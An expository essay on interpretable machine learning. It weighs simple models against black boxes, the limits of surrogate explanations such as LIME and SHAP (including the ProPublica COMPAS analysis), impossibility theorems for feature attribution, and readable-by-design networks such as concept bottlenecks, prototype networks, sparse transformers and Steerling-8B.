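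Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022) that simple models with good accuracy exist under certain conditions, roughly that the Rashomon set is large and that simple models are spread widely enough among the complex ones for some to fall inside it. Measuring the set is usually impractical, but in their experiments different algorithms tended to perform about equally well when it was large. They suggest treating similar performance as a sign that a search for a simple model may be worthwhile, a test the Broward data would pass.

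The same abundance makes it risky to draw conclusions about the world from whichever simple model one happens to find. In the lender's example, the Rashomon set contains both a rule that differs from the best model on exactly ten groups and the opposite of that rule. One predicts that young people default and the other that they repay, yet both are within a point of the best model.

Real models can disagree in this way too. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang et al., 2021) compared several algorithms for training generalized additive models and found that they can produce different, even contradictory, models that are equally accurate. A reader who saw only one of these models would not know about the disagreement. Models that used very few features could also miss patterns in the data and treat rare groups unfairly, much as one would expect from a penalty on each rule.

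Rudin considers the variety of accurate models an advantage, since an expert can choose the one that makes most sense or add further constraints without losing accuracy. That is reasonable if the expert only wants predictions, but if she wants to discover what causes reoffending, it lets her confirm what she already believes. Rudin herself says that a feature's importance in a predictive model does not reflect a causal relationship.

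### Does accuracy suffer?

Rudin calls it a myth that people must always give up accuracy to get interpretability. Her claim is strongest for tables of meaningful features. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Reading the models brought larger gains, because it exposed errors in the data that the team could correct. In a 2018 contest, FICO asked for a black box and an explanation of it. One team won a prize with an additive model instead, and Rudin reports that the readable models were as accurate as the others.

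Larger comparisons partly support her. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel et al., 2025) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine learning methods on 20 tabular datasets and concluded that there is no strict trade-off. Zapata Gonzalez also reports competitive accuracy for additive models and short formulas built on causal diagrams. But in *TabArena* (Erickson et al., 2025), a benchmark with 51 datasets, additive models rank below the leading boosted trees and neural networks, and linear models rank near the bottom. However, the ranking depends on how often one method beats another, not by how much, so a model that always lost by a tenth of a point would come last.

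These results don't show that three rules are usually enough. The additive models in these tests can have a curve for every feature and more graphs for pairs of features. A person can read each graph but may not be able to keep fifty in mind. The evidence for very short models comes from fewer problems, such as predicting rearrest, where no method does well.

Some of the gap between simple and complex models may come from building the simple ones poorly. The essay *Model Depth as Panacea and Obfuscator* gives the example of a jeweller's prices. A small red stone costs $100, a small blue one $200, a big red one $300 and a big blue one $600. No sum of separate effects fits all four prices, because blue adds $100 to a small stone and $300 to a big one. A tree that combines colour and size fits them perfectly, but so does a simpler description in which blue doubles the price and big triples it.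 The essay acknowledges that there may be no readable solution if a dataset mixes ten kinds of customer who each behave differently.

Medicine is the harder test because many recent successes there involve images. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, the philosopher Grote (2023) distinguishes a strong form of interpretability by design, which uses trees or regressions, from a moderate form, which builds readable parts into a neural network. He defends the moderate form, because he thinks a tree or regression is "unlikely to be an equal substitute" where a deep network performs extremely well on a clinical task. He also points out that the case against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is empirical, so a new kind of black box could overturn it for any given task.

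Grote would still accept some loss of benchmark accuracy for a model that behaves predictably. Several networks that seemed to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays had relied on text printed on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders, and such a model can fail when the hospital changes its equipment. If a readable model is one percentage point less accurate, a hospital with 10,000 patients a year will misclassify 100 more of them, and it has to judge whether its doctors would catch more than 100 mistakes by reading the model. Grote notes that studies have not yet shown whether readable models reduce doctors' diagnostic errors.

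## What a surrogate can establish about the original model

A court that relies on a secret score can't replace it immediately, and a hospital may have good reason to keep a network that reads scans better than any short model. In such cases, people often fit a surrogate and study that instead. What they learn about the original model depends on how they fitted and tested the surrogate.

### Imitating the whole model

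Suppose a bank wants to understand a neural network that approves or refuses loans. Its analysts take 10,000 past applications and record the network's decision on each one. They then train a small decision tree, the surrogate, to predict those decisions rather than who repaid. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of applications on which the two models agree, measured on applications not used in training. Because fidelity measures only agreement with the network, a surrogate can have perfect fidelity to a network that is usually wrong.

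*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists other names for this procedure, such as model distillation and model induction. It distinguishes surrogates that mimic all of a model's behaviour from helper models that approximate one aspect of it, such as the influence of each input, though the two are often hard to tell apart in practice.

A fidelity figure means little without a baseline. If the network approves 90 per cent of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has a fidelity of 90 per cent without explaining any of the network's decisions.

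With a good test, though, the analysts can draw a definite conclusion. Suppose the tree matches the network on all of 300 applications drawn at random. If the two disagreed on 1 per cent of applications, the chance of 300 matches in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

and it would be lower still if they disagreed more often. The analysts can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate of disagreement is below about 1 per cent. To bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent they would need about 3,000 matches and no mismatch. They must also have finished the tree before they looked at the test cases.

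The limit applies to the population that supplied the 300 applications, taken as a whole. If one applicant in 200 is under 21, a sample of 300 has a 22 per cent chance of containing none of them, and the tree could be wrong about every applicant under 21. If the bank starts lending to students next year, the 1 per cent limit does not apply to them.

### Imitating the model near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave up on imitating the whole model. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), fits a simple model only around the case that somebody asks about. For a case x and an original model f, it looks for

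ξ(x) = argmin [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here g ranges over a class of simple models, L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In the main version g is a linear model with at most K non-zero weights, and

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Each z is an altered copy of x, and z′ describes that copy in terms a reader knows, such as which words are still present. D is the distance between z and x, and σ sets how fast a copy's influence falls with that distance.

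Take a classifier that judges whether an online message comes from a forum on atheism or one on Christianity. LIME deletes words from a message at random and asks the classifier about each shortened copy. In this invented example only two words make a difference:

| Words kept | Probability of "atheism" |
|---|---|
| "Posting" and "church" | 0.90 |
| "Posting" only | 0.95 |
| "church" only | 0.40 |
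| neither | 0.45 |

The linear model 0.45 + 0.50 · Posting − 0.05 · church fits all four rows exactly, and it shows that the classifier relies mainly on "Posting", a word that has nothing to do with religion.

Ribeiro and colleagues found this fault in a real classifier that labelled 94 per cent of test messages correctly. LIME's explanation of one message gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". In the training data, "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the messages, and 99 per cent of those came from the atheism forum. The surrogate suggested what to check, and the count in the training data explained the fault.

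Whoever runs LIME has to make several choices, and each can change the result. The width σ is the most troublesome. Suppose a lender's network gives these scores to applicants who differ only in age:

| Age | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 70 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 30 |

For an applicant aged 40, the best-fitting line through the three middle ages rises by 1 point per year, while the best-fitting line through all five, equally weighted, falls by 1.4 points per year. She would therefore conclude that age helps her if the surrogate were fitted to a narrow neighbourhood and that it hurts her if the neighbourhood were wide, even though both lines are correct for their neighbourhoods.

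The reader sees at most K features, and only those that the explanation's vocabulary can express. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a network labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, hiding one patch of the picture at a time won't reveal the reason.

The altered copies are also a random sample. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this randomness because distant copies get little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that training a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) add that, as far as they know, implementations of LIME don't set aside any copies to test the fit, so a surrogate can overfit a small sample.

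Han and colleagues also object to describing a numerical feature as merely present or absent. The invented credit score has weights of 5 per year of account age, −40 per late payment and −2 per percentage point of credit in use. If "absent" means zero, then for the applicant with eight years, one late payment and 30 per cent in use, a surrogate of this kind gives weights of 40, −40 and −60, which are the true weights multiplied by her values. An applicant with no late payments would get a weight of zero for them, although her first would lower her score by 40 points. So a linear surrogate can fail to reproduce a linear model. Methods that add small random amounts to each feature, instead of deleting it, recover the true weights.

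### When the answers match for the wrong reason

High fidelity doesn't guarantee faithfulness, which requires the surrogate to describe what the original computes. Suppose a black box predicts arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences and uses no other information. An outsider knows only which of two groups each person belongs to, and he fits the rule "predict arrest for group A".

| | More than three offences | Three or fewer |
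|---|---|---|
| Group A | 450 | 50 |
| Group B | 50 | 450 |

His surrogate rule matches the box for 900 of these 1,000 people, so its fidelity is 90 per cent. Testing it on another million people from the same population would only confirm that figure. But if we changed everyone's group and kept their offences the same, all of the surrogate's answers would change without any change in the box's, and the two would agree on only 100 people.

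Even with a fidelity of 100 per cent, his rule would be wrong about what the box uses. It would reach that fidelity if everyone in group A and nobody in group B had more than three offences.

LIME could avoid this mistake if it could vary both features, because it runs the original model on altered inputs. Changing the group would never change the model's output, so a good fit would give the group a weight of zero. But the outsider needs permission to submit altered records, and he often has only a list of people and their scores.

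### ProPublica and COMPAS

Reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, were in roughly that position in 2016. They did not have the formula for the COMPAS recidivism scores, but they obtained the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and compared these with what the defendants did over the next two years (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). To study race, they fitted a logistic regression that used race, age, sex, criminal history and later offences to predict whether a defendant would get a high score.

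After these adjustments, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to receive a higher score for any future crime, and 77 per cent more likely to receive one for violent crime. The reporters wrote that their test had "isolated the effect of race".

Rudin treats this regression as a surrogate and raises the same objection as in the invented case. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could imitate a model that never uses race. ProPublica's regression did include age and criminal history, but it assumed that their effects follow a particular shape, and Rudin says COMPAS seems to be nonlinear.

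A small example shows why the shape matters. Suppose a score depends only on age and halves every ten years, from 8 points at age 20 to 4 at 30 and 2 at 40. Half of group A are 20 and half are 40, while everyone in group B is 30. The best linear model with age and group as features is

score = 13 − 0.3 · age + 1 · (group A)

The linear surrogate gives group A an extra point, though the score ignores groups, because a straight line can't follow the curve and the group feature compensates for the error. Rudin, Wang and Coker's plot of the lowest COMPAS scores at each age suggests that the real score does curve. The same error could therefore have affected ProPublica's analysis, but the plot doesn't establish how much of the 45 per cent it accounts for.

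ProPublica had already answered a similar complaint from Northpointe (now equivant), the maker of COMPAS. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* explains that the reporters were looking for "a possible relationship between race and receiving a high score" after controlling for other variables. They found a racial gap that those variables, including later offences, couldn't explain. The company's *Response to ProPublica* alleges misspecified regression models, among other errors, and still rejects the conclusion of racial bias.

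Much of this dispute comes from confusing two claims. The first is that COMPAS uses race. The regression can't establish this, and the claim appears to be literally false, since ProPublica itself reports that race is not among the 137 questions behind the scores. The second is that black and white defendants of the same age, sex and record tend to get different scores. This could be true even if the formula doesn't include race. One question, for example, is whether a parent ever went to prison, and if such answers affect the score, they could introduce a racial difference.

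Rudin is right that ProPublica's phrase about "the effect of race" went further than its evidence. But her objection doesn't show that the scores are equal for similar defendants. An analyst could study that without a surrogate by comparing the scores of defendants of the same age, sex and record. ProPublica's best-known finding doesn't depend on the regression either. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled black people as likely future criminals at almost twice the rate of white people, which anyone can calculate from the scores and arrest records.

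### Must every explanation be wrong?

Rudin also argues against surrogates in general. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because an explanation that was completely faithful to the original would equal the original, and nobody would then need the original. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly concede that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model, so they ask only for a good match near one case.

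The argument works against a surrogate meant to replace the model on every input. If a tree with four leaves matched the bank's network on every possible input, the bank could discard the network and use the tree, even if the two calculated their answers differently.

An explanation can also be exact but describe much less of the model. Suppose the network refuses everyone who has more than three late payments and no job, regardless of their other features. For an applicant who meets both conditions, this rule explains the refusal and holds without exception, but it leaves out nearly everything else about the network. It is a sufficient reason, like those programs extract from decision trees.

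Perfect faithfulness therefore doesn't require a copy of the model, so Rudin's general claim is too strong. But sampling alone usually can't prove that a rule has no exceptions. Proving that requires the model's internals and a program that can reason about them, which an outsider studying a secret score doesn't have.

Rudin makes a more practical complaint about imperfect surrogates. She argues that if an explanation model agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, so nobody can trust any of them. This is too harsh in one way, because the reader usually knows the original's answer for her own case and can ignore the explanation if the surrogate's answer differs. It is too lenient in another way. In the case of the two groups, the surrogate's explanation was wrong for all 1,000 people, including the 900 for whom the answers matched.

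Some philosophers, including Will Fleisher, defend surrogates as idealisations. Physicists learn a lot from models of gases whose molecules take up no space, though no such gas exists. On this view, a surrogate can be false in its details and still help people understand the original. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly regards explanations as models that are useful for predicting and controlling a system.

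The comparison with physics is a good one, but many surrogates don't meet the standard it sets. Engineers know roughly at what pressures the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate. A bank that uses a surrogate as an idealisation should likewise be able to say for which applicants the surrogate is inaccurate, and by how much. An idealisation also has to keep whatever matters for its purpose. The rule about group A leaves out prior offences, the only feature the black box uses, so it is not a simplification of the black box's rule.

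### What the theorems rule out

Han and colleagues prove that no local surrogate can fit well everywhere unless the original model is simple. They show that eight popular methods, including LIME and one version of SHAP, each fit a linear model to the original around a case, and differ only in which altered inputs they use and how they measure error. If even the best simple model has a largest error of d, then any surrogate that fits well in one neighbourhood has an error of at least d somewhere in another.

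Suppose a lender's estimate of risk for applicants aged 25 to 65 is lowest at 45 and rises by 1 point for each year above or below that. Any straight line used to approximate this estimate is wrong by at least 10 points at some age. The local surrogate for a 35-year-old applicant is a line that falls by 1 point per year, which matches the estimate exactly from 25 to 45 but is wrong by 40 points at 65.

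The theorem requires very few assumptions. It implies only that the explanation shouldn't be applied to a different neighbourhood, and that asking for the best explanation requires specifying a neighbourhood. It doesn't show that the surrogate is wrong at 35. If the original model belongs to the same simple class as the surrogate, d is zero and the limit disappears.

The choice of neighbourhood also affects tests of explanations. Han and colleagues tested explanations of a neural network that predicted countries' life expectancy by altering the features that each method ranked as least important. LIME did better than simple gradients when they replaced those features with zero, but worse when they added random noise. Someone could apparently make a preferred method win by choosing a test that favours it.

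Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more damaging result about methods that divide a prediction among the features. It applies to methods with two properties, both of which SHAP has. One is completeness, which requires the features' shares φ to add up to the difference between this prediction and the average over some baseline group:

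φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − average of f

The other, linearity, requires that if a model just adds up separate effects, each feature's share depends only on its own effect.

With a single feature, completeness alone is enough to cause trouble. Three networks each give a score of 60 to an applicant who earns 50,000:

| Network | If she earned slightly more | Average score | Share for income |
|---|---|---|---|
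| A | score rises | 60 | 0 |
| B | score falls | 60 | 0 |
| C | score rises | 40 | +20 |

An applicant who sees a share of 0 can't tell whether a raise would help or hurt her. Networks A and C behave identically near her income, but they give different shares because they differ in how they treat people whose incomes are far from hers.

The theorem extends this to any number of features under two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the case, and some of the baseline group must lie outside the range of interest. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size but not of linear models. Under these assumptions, if a test uses only a feature's share to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as "rises" and "falls", its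 guaranteed chances of being right about each kind add up to at most 1, the same total that tossing a coin achieves.

This guarantee concerns the worst case, so the methods might do better on real networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another complete and linear method, were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

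The result matters for published science because researchers have relied on an inference that isn't valid in general. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on a trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

They propose querying the model directly. For example, resubmitting an application with a higher income shows whether a raise would help. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, enough queries will detect any sizeable effect with a probability arbitrarily close to 1. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may act together. For ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a dependence at least 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms.

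Their theorem is about a single finished model, whereas the result in *The Attribution Impossibility* is about differences between equally good models. Its proof, verified by the proof-checking program Lean, assumes only that such models exist.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation of one prediction informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other cases, given the prediction itself and the models the reader considers possible. Suppose a lender tells a refused applicant who earns 40,000 that she would have got the loan if she earned 60,000. If she knows that the model is a tree with a single question, she can infer that the question is about income and that everyone earning above 60,000 gets a loan. If the tree could have any depth, she learns only that an applicant who earned 60,000 and was otherwise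 identical to her would get one.

SHAP, too, is provably informative about trees of limited depth and uninformative about trees of unlimited depth, and no finite number of explanations changes that. A rule that covers a region around the case is informative about trees of any depth if it has no exceptions, but not if it is right only 99 per cent of the time. The reader can use the limit on complexity only if she knows it exists.

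These results use a strict standard, under which an explanation is "informative" only if it lets the reader rule out some behaviour with certainty. A doctor who accepts probable conclusions might still learn something from an explanation that fails this test, a case Günther and colleagues leave for later work. They accept that uninformative explanations can help find bugs, as LIME did with the forum messages. They also caution that someone who wants to misdescribe the model can supply an explanation that looks acceptable.

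### Explanations as statistics

Rudin suggests calling approximations of a black box "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of "explanations". *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) develops the same idea into a general position. Given a case and a population, LIME and SHAP condense a complicated function into a few numbers, much as an average condenses a large set of incomes into one. People ask which questions an average can answer, not whether it "explains" incomes, and statisticians know that it is sensitive to a few very rich people.

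Bordt and colleagues find that many explanation methods don't answer a clear question. Finding the nearest case with a different prediction does, because it shows what would have to change. Feature-importance methods are all supposed to show which features matter, but their results differ so much that they can't all be measuring the same thing. Bordt and colleagues apply this test to readable models too. A generalized additive model can show how a prediction would respond to a change in one feature, but not whether the model will discriminate against a group once people use it. To find that out, one should measure the group's outcomes.

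*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that methods for explaining neural networks can find plausible explanations even in networks whose weights are random. Its title comes from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because they had tested a great many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper recommends also running the explanation method on a randomised copy of the model, since an explanation that is just as good there can't reflect anything the model learned.

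The paper treats every explanation as a surrogate that has to answer a stated set of questions about the original. Its quality is the average error over those questions:

L(e) = average over questions q of the distance between the original's answer and e's answer

This explains precisely what went wrong with the two groups. Suppose everyone in group A and nobody in group B has more than three offences. If the questions are only about real people, the rule about groups and the rule about offences both have zero error, and no amount of data can distinguish them. If the questions include "what would the box output if only the group changed?", the rule about groups fails. The paper proves that, when a perfect surrogate exists, removing questions can increase but never reduce the number of surrogates that look perfect.

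### Which checks support which conclusions

An auditor can match the check to the conclusion she wants to draw.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare answers on fresh, randomly drawn cases | How often the surrogate and the original agree in that population | Which features the original uses |
| Change chosen features and query the original again | That the output depends on those features in the tested cases | Whether it depends on them in other cases |
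| Analyse the original's internals | Guarantees that cover every possible input, if a program can complete the proof | Whether the model is right about the world |

Changing features is better for showing that a model depends on them than for showing that it doesn't. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who is bankrupt or unemployed. If an applicant is both, changing either feature alone leaves her refused, and a careless auditor would conclude that neither matters. The auditor has to change both together, and with many features there are too many combinations to try. Some altered records also describe people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. The original model's outputs for these records show how it behaves, but they may not matter to any applicant.

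Access to a model's internals doesn't automatically show how it works either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that researchers can switch off part of a neural network and see no change in its behaviour because another part compensates. This is much less of a problem for a short formula. If equivant published the formula behind COMPAS, an analyst could change the answers about parents and friends in a record, and see how much of the gap between black and white defendants came from those questions and how much from age and prior offences.

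## Neural networks built to be readable, and simplified copies of them

Designers of a neural network that reads hospital scans can build readable parts into it before training, rather than only fitting a surrogate to it. Grote defends this moderate form of interpretability. The readable parts belong to the model, so they can't differ from it as a surrogate can. But they may cover only a little of the calculation, and their labels may be wrong.

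### Named concepts between the input and the answer

A concept bottleneck model predicts in two steps. From an input x, such as an X-ray of a knee, the first part of the network estimates a list of concepts c, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The second part predicts the answer y from those estimates alone:

x → c → y

Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. As Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the second step was originally a linear model, so the prediction was a weighted sum of named concepts. The training data must include the correct concepts and answers, and training penalises errors in both. A doctor who notices the network has missed a bone spur can correct the estimate and see how the prediction changes.

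The first step remains a black box, since we can't see how the model got from the pixels to "bone spurs: 0.9". The explanation is therefore only as good as the match between each estimate and its label. In 2021 Mahinpei and colleagues showed that the estimates can carry information beyond what their labels describe, a fault called concept leakage.

An invented example shows how this happens. A network estimates "bone spurs" on a scale from 0 to 1 and recommends surgery if 50 times the estimate is at least 3. Cartilage damage also matters for surgery, but it isn't on the network's list of concepts. During training, the network learns to give knees without spurs an estimate of 0.02 if the cartilage is healthy and 0.08 if it is damaged. A doctor would read both as "no spurs", but the scores are 1 and 4, so the network recommends surgery for the second patient. If the doctor rounds the 0.08 down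 to 0, the network no longer recommends surgery, because the 0.08 was its only record of the damaged cartilage.

Rounding every estimate to 0 or 1 would stop this leak, though it would reduce accuracy somewhat if the list is incomplete. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that the natural remedies did not fully work, and a long row of zeros and ones can also carry unlabelled information.

Some later designs accept that no list of concepts will be complete. In 2024 Ismail and colleagues gave their network a second, unlabelled channel u for whatever the named concepts leave out:

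x → (c, u) → y

A penalty during training pushes the unlabelled part to be orthogonal to the named concepts, so that it represents different information. The model can then encode cartilage damage there instead of in the named concepts. A reader still doesn't know what the unlabelled part contains, but can see how much the prediction depends on it.

### Comparing parts of an image with stored examples

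A prototype network explains its answer by pointing to earlier images. *This Looks Like That* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, applied the idea to photographs of birds. The network turns each patch of a new photograph into a list of numbers and compares it with stored lists, the prototypes, each of which comes from a patch of a training photograph. For each prototype it keeps the score of the closest patch:

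similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here d is the distance between the two lists of numbers, and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the lists are identical. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2 and a pair at a distance of 1 scores 0.7. The network adds the weighted scores for each species and chooses the one with the highest total. The user sees pairs of patches, such as the striped breast in her photograph next to the striped breast of a known sparrow.

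The network can count patches as similar for different reasons than the user would, though she will naturally assume the reasons are the same. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021), Hoffmann and colleagues found that ordinary JPEG compression, which people would hardly notice, could change which patches the network counted as similar. By adding specially designed noise too faint to see, they could also make the network match the head of one bird to the belly of another.

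The explanations in these experiments were faithful, because the network did use those scores, but they misled people about what the scores measured. Nauta and colleagues tried to reduce the gap in *PIP-Net* (2023), which trains a network to assign the same prototype to two altered versions of a patch. The network learns to ignore the alterations its designers thought of, but it may still be sensitive to others.

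### Networks with most of their connections removed

Concept and prototype networks make one layer readable but leave the earlier layers unchanged. A more thorough approach simplifies the connections throughout the network. Merry and colleagues thought that removing connections could make a network easier to interpret. OpenAI has since tried this with transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

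*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. To test whether this made the models easier to understand, the researchers chose simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance on that task, and called what remained a circuit. In the quotation-mark circuit, one unit detects that a quotation has begun and another detects whether the mark was single or double. A later step copies the type of mark to the end of the text.

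The circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or dense, transformer that predicted text about equally well. The researchers also deleted the circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact, and performance on the task fell severely. This is better evidence than a surrogate's fidelity because it involves changing the model itself. More accurate circuits need more connections, so a circuit's size depends on how much error one will accept.

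Sparse transformers need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense ones of similar ability, and the researchers found it hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Commercial language models are far larger. The researchers therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", linear maps that convert the internal numbers of one model into those of the other. A mixture of sparse and dense layers can then process text and still make good predictions. But a sparse model used this way is a kind of surrogate, and its circuits may differ from those of the dense model.

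A circuit explains one task, but a weight in it may do something else in another task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) therefore examines weights one at a time. It compares sparse models, trained on computer code and on simple stories, with dense models, including Pythia-70m, a small public language model. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense models. The paper also counts the zeros, which it calls trivially interpretable, and concludes that a large fraction of all the weights can be explained. The figure for non-zero weights is more informative, because a network could be almost all zeros and still depend entirely on a few weights that nobody understands.

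### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, applied the concept bottleneck to a full language model, Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters. It is meant to show users which input words affected any text it produces, which concepts contributed to that text, and which training texts resemble it.

No suitable list of concepts existed for such a model, so the researchers built one. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had another language model tag each passage with its topics, tone and purpose. This produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct. The researchers grouped and merged these into just over 33,000 concepts, ranging from broad subjects such as "politics" to single programming techniques. They then trained a model to label a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces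 of words) with these concepts.

Their standard for a correct label was lenient. A language model rated each label's relevance to its passage from 1 to 5, and a rating of 2, meaning the concept was only minimally present, counted as a success. On matched samples, people's ratings were about 0.4 points higher than the model's. The researchers acknowledge that a language model can write a fluent label for unrelated passages, and they ran a separate study to test whether people would recognise the concepts.

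In Steerling, the bottleneck sits between the transformer and the last layer. The last layer gives every word in the vocabulary a score, and the bottleneck makes the score for a word y a sum:

score(y) = Σ φ(c, y) + ρ(y)

The first term adds up the contributions of all the concepts, and ρ is the remainder that no concept accounts for. Suppose the word "penalty" gets 2.0 points from football, 0.6 from criminal law and 0.4 from the remainder, for a total of 3.0. Switching football off at this layer lowers the score to exactly 1.0. The explanation can't be wrong about this effect, because the model computes the score with this same sum. A user can also switch off a concept to steer the model away from it without retraining.

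To measure the effect of an input word, the researchers hide it and see how much the score changes. Methods like LIME and SHAP do something similar, but ordinary language models aren't trained on text with missing words and may respond to it erratically. This objection doesn't apply to Steerling, a diffusion model trained to fill in words hidden at random. Even so, if either of two words could produce the output alone, hiding them one at a time will make both look irrelevant, as with the applicant who was bankrupt and unemployed.

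The answers about training texts are weaker still, because they show only which texts the model represents similarly to its output. Madsen and colleagues say they are not claiming that those texts caused the output.

They call a model inherently interpretable if its training ensures five things:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation are part of the calculation that produces the output |
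| Agreement | The explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes a variable |
| Validity | The training prepared the model for changes of that kind |
| Interpretation | The description that people see fits the variable |
| Coverage | The named variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the rest is reported |

A model with leaking concepts can meet the first three conditions and fail the fourth. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The model's arithmetic would correctly show how much the variable contributes, but a reader checking for discrimination would see only "sports". The reader can't detect the leak from the arithmetic alone, though training can discourage it by penalising variables that deviate from their labels.

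The fifth condition matters because the sum is exact however little the concepts contribute. If the remainder made up nearly all of a prediction, the decomposition would be, in the paper's words, "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". Merry and colleagues make a similar complaint about the regression with 10,000 features. Steerling's training penalises a large remainder, and in the researchers' experiments larger models sent more of their predictions through concepts, though part of each prediction still goes unexplained.

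Even the explained part begins late in the calculation. The concept module has about 4 per cent of the model's parameters, and the transformer in front of it computes how strongly a concept such as football is present in a text, in a way nobody can read. Madsen and colleagues describe inherent interpretability as "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and say they are not claiming that people can understand the entire model. By Lipton's standards, Steerling is neither simulatable nor decomposable. An auditor can still get an exact figure for how much a named concept added to a word's score, which no surrogate can guarantee.

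The researchers made two comparisons to measure how much the concept module reduces performance. First, they trained models of many sizes, with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The module made the models slightly less efficient, and this loss stayed about the same as the models grew. They also compared Steerling-8B with public models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing, and its average benchmark results came within about 10 per cent of theirs. The first comparison is more useful for the debate about accuracy because it isolates the effect of the module, while in the second the amount of training and the type of model also differ.

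Madsen and colleagues also report that models became easier to understand as they grew. They base this on four measures of the model itself, such as how accurately it predicts concepts and how well its internal representation of a concept matches the label. A person might still struggle to use an explanation that involves dozens of concepts out of 33,000. Measuring people's speed and accuracy with such explanations would require a test like the one Lage and colleagues ran on decision sets.

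### Simplified copies that fail on new kinds of input

Most networks in use have no readable parts, so researchers often simplify what they find inside. For each word in a text, a transformer layer produces a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers may keep only the few directions in which these lists vary most, or sort the lists into a small number of groups. They can then draw the result and describe what the network seems to be doing.

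Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether such descriptions hold beyond the data that produced them. They put the simplified numbers back into the network to make a working copy, then compared the copy's predictions with the original's. One task was to complete computer code. Another used sequences of brackets in which every bracket must close in the right order. After "( [ { }", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is "]", so the network has to find the most recent bracket still open.

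The simplified copies matched the originals well on data like the training data, but consistently less well on test sets that differed from it in a systematic way. Sometimes the original handled the new inputs and the copy failed, and sometimes the copy did better than the original.

Either kind of mismatch could mislead a reader. A network might, for example, track how deeply each bracket is nested, after training on sequences with at most five levels. A researcher makes a simplified copy by sorting the network's internal numbers into five groups, one per level, and the copy works perfectly on the training data. Given eight levels, the copy puts the deepest brackets into one group, while the original may still distinguish them. Someone who studied the copy would conclude that the network can't track more than five levels.

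Suppose the original also reacts slightly to the total length of a sequence, which doesn't matter in training but causes mistakes on long inputs. The grouping discards this reaction, so the copy handles long inputs correctly. The researcher would see a clean, general method for matching brackets in the copy and trust the original on long inputs, where it fails.

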